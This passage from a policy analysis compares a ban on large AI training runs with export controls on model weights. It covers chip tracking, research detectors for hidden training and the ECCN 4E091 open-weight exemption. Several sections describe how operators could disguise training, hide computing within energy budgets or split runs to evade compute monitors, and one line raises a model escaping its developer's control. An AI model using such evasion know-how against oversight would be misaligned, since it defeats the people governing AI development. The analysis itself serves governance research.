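This knowledge is very hard to contain. An important idea may fit into a sentence or two, as Toner points out, and researchers take it with them when they change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which insights can get out, including casual conversations, conference talks and screens visible to visitors. The experts they consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could readily use human sources. A company can divide its research so that fewer people know all of it, but researchers make slower progress when they cannot talk to one another.

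The AI Diffusion Rule did little about any of this. Paragraph 14 of the security conditions required data center operators to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as carefully as the weights. That requirement would have covered documents and code on their systems, but not a researcher who left for a competitor. Trade-secret law can punish some of these leaks, as Ding's conviction shows, though usually long after the information has got out. Much of what researchers learn on the job is not a trade secret.

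### What a weights rule can stop or delay

A weights rule would work most reliably against transfers made openly by companies that want to keep doing business with the United States. An American developer would not sell a covered model to an unapproved buyer, and a data center operator in Norway that needed next year's chips would store the weights as BIS required. This would be useful because the LLaMA and Mistral leaks both began with voluntary sharing. The rule would be less effective against a foreign developer that secretly moved its own weights, especially one that BIS could not audit.

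A weights rule would mostly delay Chinese developers in matching American models. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security, partly because American developers have more computing power. If that continues, stealing the best American model would save a Chinese developer roughly seven months, and even perfect security could not make the American lead much longer. Distillation and leaked know-how may already have helped Chinese developers catch up.

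The delay could be longer for a terrorist group, which has neither the chips nor the researchers to train a comparable model. It would have to steal one, or wait until somebody published one or sold access with weak safeguards. A rule that required every holder to meet RAND's security level 3 would make theft much harder for the group, even if a determined state could still succeed.

Guarding the weights also matters more when a developer has not released a model, because outsiders cannot query the model to distill it. But developers are likely to keep their unreleased models in the United States, where the AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions did not apply.

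## Can a ban on training runs be enforced?

A large training run is much harder to hide than a copied file. Someone could send Kimi K3's weights out of a building in about 75 minutes, but 50,000 H100s need 58 days to complete 10^26 training operations and draw roughly 50 megawatts while doing so. To enforce a ban, however, officials must also know where the chips are, find out what they are computing, add up the operations behind each model, and punish companies that exceed the limit. BIS would depend on others for most of this work.

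| | Company using its own chips | Cloud provider | Host government | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Knows it | Knows it for its own sites | Can check customs records, permits and power connections, and send inspectors | Has licence applications and exporters' records, but relies on reports after delivery |
| Type of computing | Knows it | Can measure power, network traffic and chip use, usually without seeing the customer's code | Can inspect sites or demand records | Has no direct view |
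| Operations per model | Knows its own total | Can count what each customer rents from it | Could combine figures from providers on its territory | Could combine figures from many countries, if companies reported them |
| Response to a breach | Can stop the run | Can cut off the customer | Can fine, prosecute or seize chips | Can refuse further chips and penalize companies within its reach |

### Where the chips are

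The Brazilian company in the earlier examples would be easy to find. It now needs a licence to import its 50,000 chips, and a building that houses that many needs cooling equipment large enough to show up in satellite images. Smuggled chips are harder to find, as are chips that an owner bought years ago and has since moved.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models take less computing to train. They cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI matched only 15 percent of the chips to a particular facility, but it looked only for very large facilities, and a government could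 also use informants and confidential sales records.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would complete 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in about ten months. A site near this size limit could therefore break a ban set at either level. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding suppliers' records and inspections, but warns that a well-hidden site with good security would be hard to find even then.

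BIS could also use the chips themselves to check where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a check in which a chip responds to a coded message from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. A few dozen such servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. The method would work best with owners who want to stay on good terms with BIS, since others could disconnect their chips, but BIS would at least have a reason to investigate a chip that stopped responding.

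### What the chips are computing

During training, unlike inference, chips calculate adjustments to the model's weights and apply them. When thousands of chips train one model together, they normally all compute and then all share their adjustments, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the whole data center's power use rises and falls with the cycle. Inference usually has no such rhythm because users' requests arrive irregularly. Inference also leaves more power unused. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements in which training peaked at about 3 percent below the rated power, and inference at about 21 percent below.

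Researchers have tested several ways of detecting these differences. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters that Nvidia chips already have, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with at most eight chips working together. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training, retrained their detector on them, and tested it on disguises it had not been trained on. In the last round, the people inventing the disguises could study the detector.

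An operator controls the software that reads a chip's counters and could make it report false numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on that software by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and measuring the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power as the chip updated the weights.

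In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also measured the current drawn by one H200. Kimpson recorded the chip doing work that the operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different, rather than building a detector to recognize training. An inspector using this method does not have to anticipate every way an operator might disguise training.

These methods need a sensor or a trustworthy counter for every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead looked for the rhythm of training in readings from one power meter for a whole data center. They used simulated readings, and their method needs at least two readings a second.

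| Study | Ordinary use | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Classified 98.2% correctly; raised false alarms on 3.06% of other work | Caught 43–87% in the hardest tests with unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Classified 97% correctly | Caught at least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises and 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra test for the dip in power |
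| Kimpson | Raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Caught all 188 hidden episodes |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Caught at least 96% of runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate | Caught 87% of runs within a day against the best disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% |

The evidence on network traffic is more limited. Ansari describes a classifier that identified training with 95 percent accuracy from power, network and chip-use data, but the operators being monitored were not trying to hide anything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data center. An inspector could later ask the operator to show that its declared work produced that traffic. The device is still a design, with no measured error rates.

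### Why laboratory accuracy may not hold

None of these tests involved a working cluster of thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues' model had 168 million weights, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. They based their simulation on a published model of training power that its creators could not fully test because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. Larger clusters may be easier to monitor. When Rahman and Tajdari spread disguised training over several chips, their detector caught at least 99.6 percent of it, partly because of the traffic between the chips.

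Small error rates also add up. If 50,000 chips were only answering customers' questions, a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent would flag about 1,500 of them at any moment. A 1 percent rate for every five minutes of facility power data means roughly three false alarms a day. Inspectors can reduce these numbers by waiting for repeated alarms, as Kimpson and colleagues did to reach a rate of 0.1 percent. Waiting helps less if some lawful job always resembles training, and the researchers note that some kinds of inference may have a similar rhythm.

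An operator who wants to hide a training run can study the monitor and choose the disguise it is worst at detecting. In Kimpson's tests, an operator who trained a model while inspectors were recording its declared work could cause the monitor to treat training as normal. The monitor then missed hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. Testing the monitor with a known training job exposed some of these failures but not all. Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise in response to the monitor.

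The inspector also needs readings that the operator cannot alter. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), current chips offer little trusted information about their own use. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would hold against a data center's owner only if new hardware protected the counters from tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that even this hardware would reveal nothing about data centers that lack it. An outside probe avoids the problem but requires access to the building. BIS could make access a condition of a chip licence, though its inspectors would probably need the host government's consent too.

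However, the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In an experiment with a very small model, the disguise that worked best against the facility meter needed 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model. At that rate, a 58-day run would take 112 days. A ban could therefore slow down a determined cheater without catching it. But of 200 simulated runs that used this disguise, the test would probably have missed 25 however long it continued.

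These detectors show that training is happening but not how much total compute has gone into each model, so they cannot show whether training has exceeded a ban's limit. They will go off every day at a data center that may lawfully train small models.

### Reinforcement learning and the meaning of training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference. The company Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 computers or groups of computers. Inference took four times as much computing as adjusting the weights, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

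A ban would have to define which of these operations count. Suppose a developer uses 2.5 × 10^25 operations to adjust the weights and four times as many, 10^26, to make the attempts. If both count, the developer has exceeded a limit of 10^26. If only the adjustments count, it has used a quarter of the limit and could improve the model further by using more computing for attempts.

Counting both the model's attempts and the adjustments to its weights is closer to the purpose of a ban but harder to enforce. A chip does the same work whether its answer goes to a customer or into a training set, so inspectors can't tell the two uses apart by measuring power. The chips making the attempts can also be far from those adjusting the weights, because developers can use a slightly outdated copy of the model for the attempts. Inspectors might therefore visit a data center that runs only inference and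 still be looking at most of a training run. A company might also decide months later to train on answers it produced for customers.

The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with a similar problem by counting some of the operations used to generate data with another model. A ban could also count the operations a model uses to produce its own attempts, but BIS would have to rely on the developer's records to do so.

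### Adding up operations across sites and months

Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the customer approaches the limit. But one provider's records do not cover chips the customer rents elsewhere or owns. Job size alone is also a poor clue when the operator is under suspicion, because the operator can split one large job into several ordinary-looking ones, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes.

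Electricity bills would not reliably expose hidden computing either. The energy needed for one operation varies with the type of numbers, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips and found that an operator could hide extra computing equal to at least 41 percent of a machine's declared capacity without using more energy than its declared work could explain. The figure fell to 5.9 percent under the strictest conditions they considered, in which inspectors could rerun the declared work and monitor the chips' settings.

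If the same shares applied to 50,000 H100s and all the hidden operations were useful for training, a developer could complete a 10^26-operation run in 57 days with the 41 percent share, or in about 13 months with only 5.9 percent. Meters inside the chips could count operations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

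Developers can also divide a run between sites. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs across several clusters from runs that rely on a community of contributors. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that both could help developers stay below legal thresholds, although export controls remain relevant.

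Training runs by volunteers over the internet are still far from 10^26 operations. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23, about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models. These runs had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the most advanced models, but Epoch AI doubted that such projects would gather enough chips to catch up this decade. The largest run so far, which *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes, came in March 2026. Its model has 72 billion weights, so it would need about 230 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 operations.

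The computers that trained Covenant-72B compressed their updates more than 146-fold before sending them. BIS's 2023 idea of limiting data transfers from a set of 256 chips to one gigabyte a second relied on updates being large. If the same compression worked for a model with 500 billion weights, the transfers that made a large run impractical in the earlier example would take about eight days instead of more than three years. The limit would then do little to prevent large runs across several sets of chips.

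Large companies have ordinary reasons to use these methods too. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a single run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build larger single sites first. Google researchers published a version that does not keep all the sites synchronized, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Charles and colleagues, 2026). The facility meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated detects only synchronized training. It might still work at each site if the chips there are synchronized with each other, but it would not show that the sites were training the same model.

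A rich company that spread a run over many small, unregistered sites would be harder to stop than volunteers. Rahman (2026) simulated this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that such a company could exceed the usual legal thresholds within two years. But the hardware for a distributed run of 10^26 operations would cost more than a hundred times as much as for one of 10^25, and the resulting model would only match one from an efficient central run of about 2 × 10^25. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, examining companies' accounts, and registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

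A developer can also split a run into stages months apart. To count the stages as one run, an investigator must know that one stage started from the weights another produced, and cannot learn this from power readings. Ansari describes proposals for developers to save fingerprints of the weights at intervals, so that inspectors could repeat parts of the training and check that they got the same result. These methods need more research, and a developer could still leave a stage out of its records.

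### Punishing a breach

A training run does not break a limit of 10^26 operations until it has used that many. If inspectors find the Brazilian company training a model in the first week, they may have to wait another seven weeks before it has broken the limit. A ban would work better if companies had to declare large runs in advance, because an undeclared run would then be an offence from the first day. Rahman describes a similar proposed treaty, which would forbid initial training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24.

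BIS's most useful penalty would be to refuse the company more chips. BIS would probably need less evidence for this than for a prosecution, which matters when the evidence is a statistical detector's output and an estimate of operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest fining data centers and seizing chips, but BIS would need the host government's help to do either abroad. A cloud provider could act faster by closing the customer's account, although the customer might find another provider in a country with weaker rules.

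Stopping a run does not undo the training already done. If officials shut down the company's 58-day run on day 40, the company will already have completed about 7 × 10^25 operations and will probably have saved the weights along the way, so it could finish the model somewhere else. BIS could order the company to delete its copies but could not easily check that it had. The ban would then depend on controlling a file, which is the main difficulty with a weights rule.

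### Training operations as a stand-in for danger

A company can obey a ban and still build a dangerous model if the number of operations used in training is a poor measure of danger. BIS relied on the general link between computing and performance when it set the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that as developers add computing and data, a model's errors in predicting text fall at a fairly predictable rate, and models that make fewer such errors tend to do better at practical tasks. Regulators could therefore estimate roughly how capable a new model would be and concentrate on the few companies that could afford the largest runs. Caputo adds that the relationship is inexact and that some abilities appear unexpectedly.

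A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, officials would have to cut a limit of 10^26 operations to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years to keep the same models out of reach. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a run at the lower limit in 37 days, and 1,000 could do it in a year while drawing about one megawatt. Lowering the limit would therefore make the ban harder to enforce, because it would cover runs at sites that satellites may miss.

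Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Caputo argued in January 2025 that such reasoning undermines laws that focus on the initial training. The argument applies even if larger training runs still improve models, because reasoning can add to those improvements. A ban on training would not limit such reasoning. The remote-access rule partly limits it for Chinese companies, because the rule covers computing power for running models as well as training them.

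Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, weakens the measure further. A ban could also count the operations used to train the teacher model, as the AI Diffusion Rule sometimes did, but BIS would first have to find out which model produced the answers.

All these changes also affect a weights rule that uses the same threshold. Under ECCN 4E091, a developer would have had to count operations for reinforcement learning and for runs across several sites and stages, and a very capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have escaped control. But under a weights rule, the total matters only when somebody wants to transfer the model. Officials could then test the finished model and rely less on the operation count. A ban has to apply before such tests are possible, and only a ban requires inspectors to find hidden data centers and recognize training while it is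 happening.

### If each rule fails

If inspectors miss a forbidden run, one developer has a forbidden model. Officials may still discover it later, for example when the developer starts selling access, and cut off the developer's supply of chips. If officials miss a stolen or unlawfully exported copy of the weights, the new holder can make more copies, and officials may never find them all. An occasional miss therefore undermines a ban on training runs less than it undermines a rule on weights, provided the developer does not share the weights.

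A developer that breaks a ban on training runs could publish the model's weights, sell them or lose them to a thief. The undetected run would then do as much damage as an undetected copy of existing weights. The developer has some reason to keep its model secret, but it cannot ask the authorities for help protecting it. Governments that choose a ban would still need good security for any large model trained despite it.

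The comparison also assumes that the original developer is not the main danger. If the developer is a hostile state, or if the model could escape its developer's control, a single missed run could cause a disaster. A stolen model will not necessarily spread, because an intelligence service that steals one may guard it closely to keep its advantage. The theft then adds one holder, much as a missed run does. A terrorist group may be more willing to share a stolen model, though running a very large one still takes expensive chips.

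A stolen model becomes less valuable as better ones appear, unless it can already help with something irreversible, such as making a biological weapon. A company that gets away with one forbidden run, however, still has the chips and staff to train a stronger model the next year.

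## How open-weight releases affect each rule

Neither a weights rule nor a training ban can recover a model's weights once the developer has published them. A training ban applies to a large training run whether or not the developer plans to publish the result. The AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled weights, did not limit publication, and each new open model could also free closed models from the rule's licence requirement.

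### The two notes to ECCN 4E091

The exemption consists of two notes to ECCN 4E091, the rule's entry for weights. Note 1 covers open-weight models and models derived from them. Published weights needed no licence, however many operations their training took. A company could also retrain a published model, keep the result private and export it freely, as long as the extra training stayed within an allowance. The allowance was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a figure defined in Note 2, whichever was higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble, but the regulatory text, which carries the legal force, has 2.5 × 10^25. The latter also fits the rest of the rule better because it is a quarter of the 10^26 threshold.

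Under Note 2, a closed model needed no licence if training it took fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model's capability using the most efficient published methods. The note compares training operations, while the preamble compares abilities, exempting closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The two tests can give different answers. A mediocre model could exceed the note's threshold if its developer wasted computing, and a developer with excellent secret methods could train a model far better than anything published while staying below it.

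BIS called for "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" to decide which models are equally capable, but did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them. A developer could classify its own model using guidance from BIS, or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (a government testing body) and the Department of Energy, if they had published any. It could also ask BIS to decide.

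The rules for counting operations also favored open models. A developer that trained a model heavily on another model's unpublished answers had to add the operations used to train the other model to its own total, unless the other model's weights were published.

### A worked example

Suppose it would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best open model. Two American companies have closed models: Alder, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and Birch, which took 5 × 10^26. Both are above the rule's base threshold of 10^26, but Alder is below the Note 2 figure of 3 × 10^26, so only Birch's owner needs a licence under 4E091 to export the weights. The retraining allowance is a quarter of the Note 2 figure, or 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

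A third company downloads the best open model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and trains it further in private. If it adds 7 × 10^25 operations, it is within the allowance and needs no licence. If it adds 8 × 10^25, it needs a licence because it exceeds the allowance and its total of 3.8 × 10^26 is also above the Note 2 figure. The company could add more operations without needing a licence if it started from an older open model. If that model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the company could add 1.4 × 10^26 and still be exempt under Note 2, because the total would be 2.9 × 10^26.

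Now suppose researchers publish better algorithms that halve the number of operations needed to match the best open model. If BIS recalculated the figure, the results would change:

| | Training operations | Figure of 3 × 10^26 | Figure of 1.5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10^26 | No licence | Licence |
| Birch | 5 × 10^26 | Licence | Licence |
| Retraining allowance | | 7.5 × 10^25 | 3.75 × 10^25 |

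Alder would need a licence, although the open model would still be as good as Alder and might well be better. BIS anticipated this. Under the last sentence of Note 2, the figure "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so the right-hand column never applies and Alder still needs no licence. The figure can still rise when somebody publishes a better model.

Holding the figure steady causes a different problem, because closed developers can use the better algorithms too. With 2.9 × 10^26 operations, Alder's owner could now train a model that would previously have taken 5.8 × 10^26. The new model would probably be better than Birch and anything published, yet it would need no licence. If the computing needed keeps halving every eight months, as it did for language models between 2012 and 2023, then after two years 2.9 × 10^26 operations would be enough to train a model that had needed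 2.3 × 10^27. BIS wrote that it wanted to give exporters certainty about the exclusion, but a fixed figure would gradually exempt frontier models from licensing unless BIS revised it.

### Why BIS exempted open models

BIS gave several reasons in January 2025 for exempting open-weight models, some of which depended on the state of the field at the time. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, because their developers used less computing power and lacked the closed developers' secret methods. Exempting open models therefore seemed likely to do little harm.

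BIS also concluded that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use them to study model safety and develop defenses against cyberattacks, and governments could examine the risks for themselves. Small companies could build products, such as translation software, that need expertise the leading developers don't have. BIS set the retraining allowance because such users often have to fine-tune a model before it is useful.

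Most of these benefits don't depend on very large models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, describes a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for the Māori language and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone. Training a model small enough to run on a phone takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. Examples like these are good reasons not to restrict open models in general, but they have little bearing on whether to exempt the largest ones. The research benefits are a better argument for exempting those, because studying the dangers of a very capable model requires access to one.

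BIS reasoned that an adversary who can download the best open model has no incentive to steal a weaker closed one. This is sensible if the closed model is weaker at what the adversary wants to do, but an average of popular benchmarks may not show that. Kimi K3 came within five points of Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index of general ability but did far worse than the best closed models in the government hacking tests of July 2026. A closed model could be no better than K3 on average and still be worth stealing for its hacking ability.

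Open models may have caught up in hacking since then. A November report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China cites an American developer, which reported in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That American model had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If the comparison is right, BIS's argument about theft would hold for hacking too, but its judgment that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks would be harder to defend.

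BIS's reasons for not controlling open weights are also hard to reconcile with its argument that closed weights need controls because a single leak can be permanent. Publication is just as permanent and reaches far more people. The decision is easier to justify legally, since the export regulations generally exclude published technology and the Constitution limits the government's power to stop publication.

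### The best open models in late 2026

Open models are now only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

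The best American open model was Amazon Ergo, released on December 1. It scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The Chinese company Alibaba makes the popular Qwen models, and DeepSeek and Zhipu also publish strong ones. *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news story about a survey by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that Chinese developers made most of the site's most popular open models.

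Mozilla found a similar lag when it compared the longest tasks that open and closed models can complete. It also cites a similar average lag from Epoch AI's index of general ability.

| Source | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| 凤凰网 | Leading open models | 2 to 5 months |
| Mozilla | Open models, by length of task | About 4.4 months |
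| Epoch AI | Open models, average | About 4 months |

Raschka's figures show no clear trend. When their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap may be narrowing on that measure.

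These numbers depend on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to compare models from different periods on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its time. That would have been a practical problem for Note 2. If BIS had kept the same tests for long, the best open and closed models might both have scored close to the maximum and looked equally capable. An exporter would also have had a reason to pick favorable tests. For example, a report in a Chinese business newspaper, *Kimi K3全栈开源，创下平台成立以来最快发布增长纪录* (李, 2026), says that Kimi K3 ranked first for building web interfaces when it came out, ahead of the leading closed models.

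The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, which 4E091 would have covered too. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true lag behind the best existing model is probably longer.

### Has an open model passed 10^26 operations?

It is uncertain whether any open model has taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used for Kimi K3's main training, which chips they were, or how much data it trained on, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explanation of K3's technical report. But the model's size allows a rough estimate. K3 has 2.78 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Under BIS's formula of six operations per active weight per token, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Training on 50 trillion tokens would take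 only about 3 × 10^25.

Moonshot's likely hardware also suggests that its training runs used fewer than 10^26 operations. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) thinks that Moonshot had thousands of chips comparable to the H100 but no large installation of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, and Moonshot has put out major releases about every six months. The hardware estimate would be too low if Moonshot used a cluster of GB300s in Thailand, as White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleges.

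K3's later training makes its total computing use harder to guess. Moonshot created more than 51 million temporary computing environments in which the model practiced or took tests, according to *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停* (许, 2026). Much of this work was probably reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of computing.

Amazon Ergo is smaller, with 1.1 trillion weights, 55 billion of them used at a time, according to Raschka's gallery of models. Training it would take about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. It is therefore quite possible that the best open models, American and Chinese, are all still below the threshold BIS chose in January 2025.

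### What the exemption would free today

If 4E091 were still in force, Kimi K3 would almost certainly count as published. Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, weights are published if the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on. 许 reports that K3's licence requires a company that sells access to AI models to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months, and requires very large products to display the model's name. These terms limit some kinds of business, but they don't stop anyone from sharing the weights.

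The effect on closed models depends on whether BIS followed the preamble or the note. The preamble compares abilities, so if BIS had followed it and used the same index as Raschka, any closed model scoring below 337 would now need no licence. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to reach that score, at the start of September, so every closed model publicly available before then, including Fable 5, would not need one. BIS would still control Fable 5.2, other recent models with higher scores, and unreleased models better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, if each took at least 10^26 operations to train.

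Because Note 2 compares operations, it could give nearly the opposite result. Suppose a developer could match Kimi K3.1 Pro with 6 × 10^25 operations. The Note 2 figure would then be below the base threshold of 10^26, and the exemption would have no effect, because closed models below that threshold never needed a licence. A company would need a licence to export a closed 2025 model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, even if K3.1 Pro was better in every way. The retraining allowance would be 2.5 × 10^25 operations, because a quarter of 6 × 10^25 is only 1.5 × 10^25.

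BIS clearly did not intend this. It expected strong open models to require a lot of computing, so that each better release would raise the figure. Moonshot says it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous generation, and it published many of the methods. Under the note's wording, the more efficiently Chinese developers train, the less their releases do to free American models from control.

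The control would therefore cover the newest and unreleased models on either reading, but its coverage of nearly all older models is uncertain. BIS could have settled this by publishing guidance or changing the note, but an exporter in December 2026 with only the text would not know whether a large closed model from last year needed a licence.

### Publishing to escape control

Note 1 also gave developers a reason to publish. Suppose the Brazilian company from the earlier examples has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the Note 2 figure is too low to exempt it. The company needs a licence to copy the weights to its data center in Chile, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. If the company publishes the weights instead, it can download them in Chile without a licence, but the Chinese army and any terrorist group with enough chips to run the model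 can download them too.

This incentive would be weak for most leading closed developers. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to their models and would lose much of that income if anyone could run a free copy. Publishing is easier for companies that make their money in other ways, such as Amazon, which rents out computers, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that people need to run open models.

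Moonshot had another motive to publish its weights, because others could then serve the model on their own computers. Three days after it announced Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it did not have enough computing power to meet demand, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Companies like Moonshot would probably publish with or without a weights rule. The rule matters more to a foreign developer that would prefer to sell its model abroad but cannot get a licence.

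BIS could have removed this incentive only by controlling publication or by making licences easier to get. A smaller fix would have been to let developers store weights in more countries if they met the security conditions. The Brazilian company could then have used its own data center in Chile without publishing the model's weights.

A foreign developer's release could also end the control on American closed models. Under the preamble's interpretation, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4 would have ended the control on every closed model with a lower score, for all destinations. Other export controls, such as those on weapons work, would still have applied. BIS accepted this effect because it reasoned that a control on weaker models no longer protects anything.

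This makes a US licence requirement depend partly on decisions in China. If open models stay about three months behind, each new closed model would need a licence for about three months, and some exporters would wait for the requirement to end. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing stopped companies from publishing those models, the best new open models might be American. At Amazon Ergo's present lag, the control would then last nearly six months.

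American agencies say that Moonshot used distillation, training K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. If so, Moonshot reproduced some of a closed model's abilities in an open-weight model without having the closed model's weights. Under the exemption, K3's release could then have lifted the controls on other closed American models.

### Open models under a training ban

A training ban would be harder to escape by publishing weights, because a developer would have broken it before it had any weights to publish. Whether a ban would have stopped Kimi K3 depends on the compute limit and on which chips Moonshot used. If Moonshot trained K3 on GB300s in Thailand, it used hardware that US law covers. A limit of 10^26 operations might still have allowed the run, but a limit of 10^25 probably would not have, since K3 would have passed it after training on about 16 trillion tokens.

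Three groups of open models would remain outside an American export rule:

- **Models trained in the United States.** A US developer could train a model of any size and publish it, and foreign companies could download what the ban stopped them from making.
- **Models trained on chips beyond the reach of US law.** Huawei adapted its chips to run Kimi K3 on the day the weights came out, as 李 reports. Training a model that size on them is harder, but a ban would give Chinese companies more reason to try.
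- **Models that already exist.** Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon Ergo can keep it.

A ban would also need a rule for whether a model's original training counts toward the limit when someone retrains it. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a published model took 9 × 10^25. If the original training counts, a hospital that adds 2 × 10^25 operations breaks the law. It might not know this, because developers like Moonshot do not publish their totals. If the count restarts with each download, a company could add almost 10^26 operations and produce a model that took nearly twice the limit. It could then publish that model, and another company could add as much again.

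The retraining allowance in Note 1 would be a reasonable compromise because it depends mainly on how much training the new developer adds, which that developer knows. An allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 operations would be generous for a hospital but much too small for a company seeking another large gain in ability. However, several companies could retrain the model in turn, each using its own allowance and publishing the result, so a ban might need to count all retraining since the original release.

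Efficient training also makes a compute limit harder to maintain. A US-China Economic and Security Review Commission publication, quoted in The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, found that China's open ecosystem lets it innovate near the frontier despite "significant compute constraints". When one developer publishes its methods along with its weights, other developers can train more capable models within the same limit. Officials would then have to lower the limit faster than if developers kept their methods secret.

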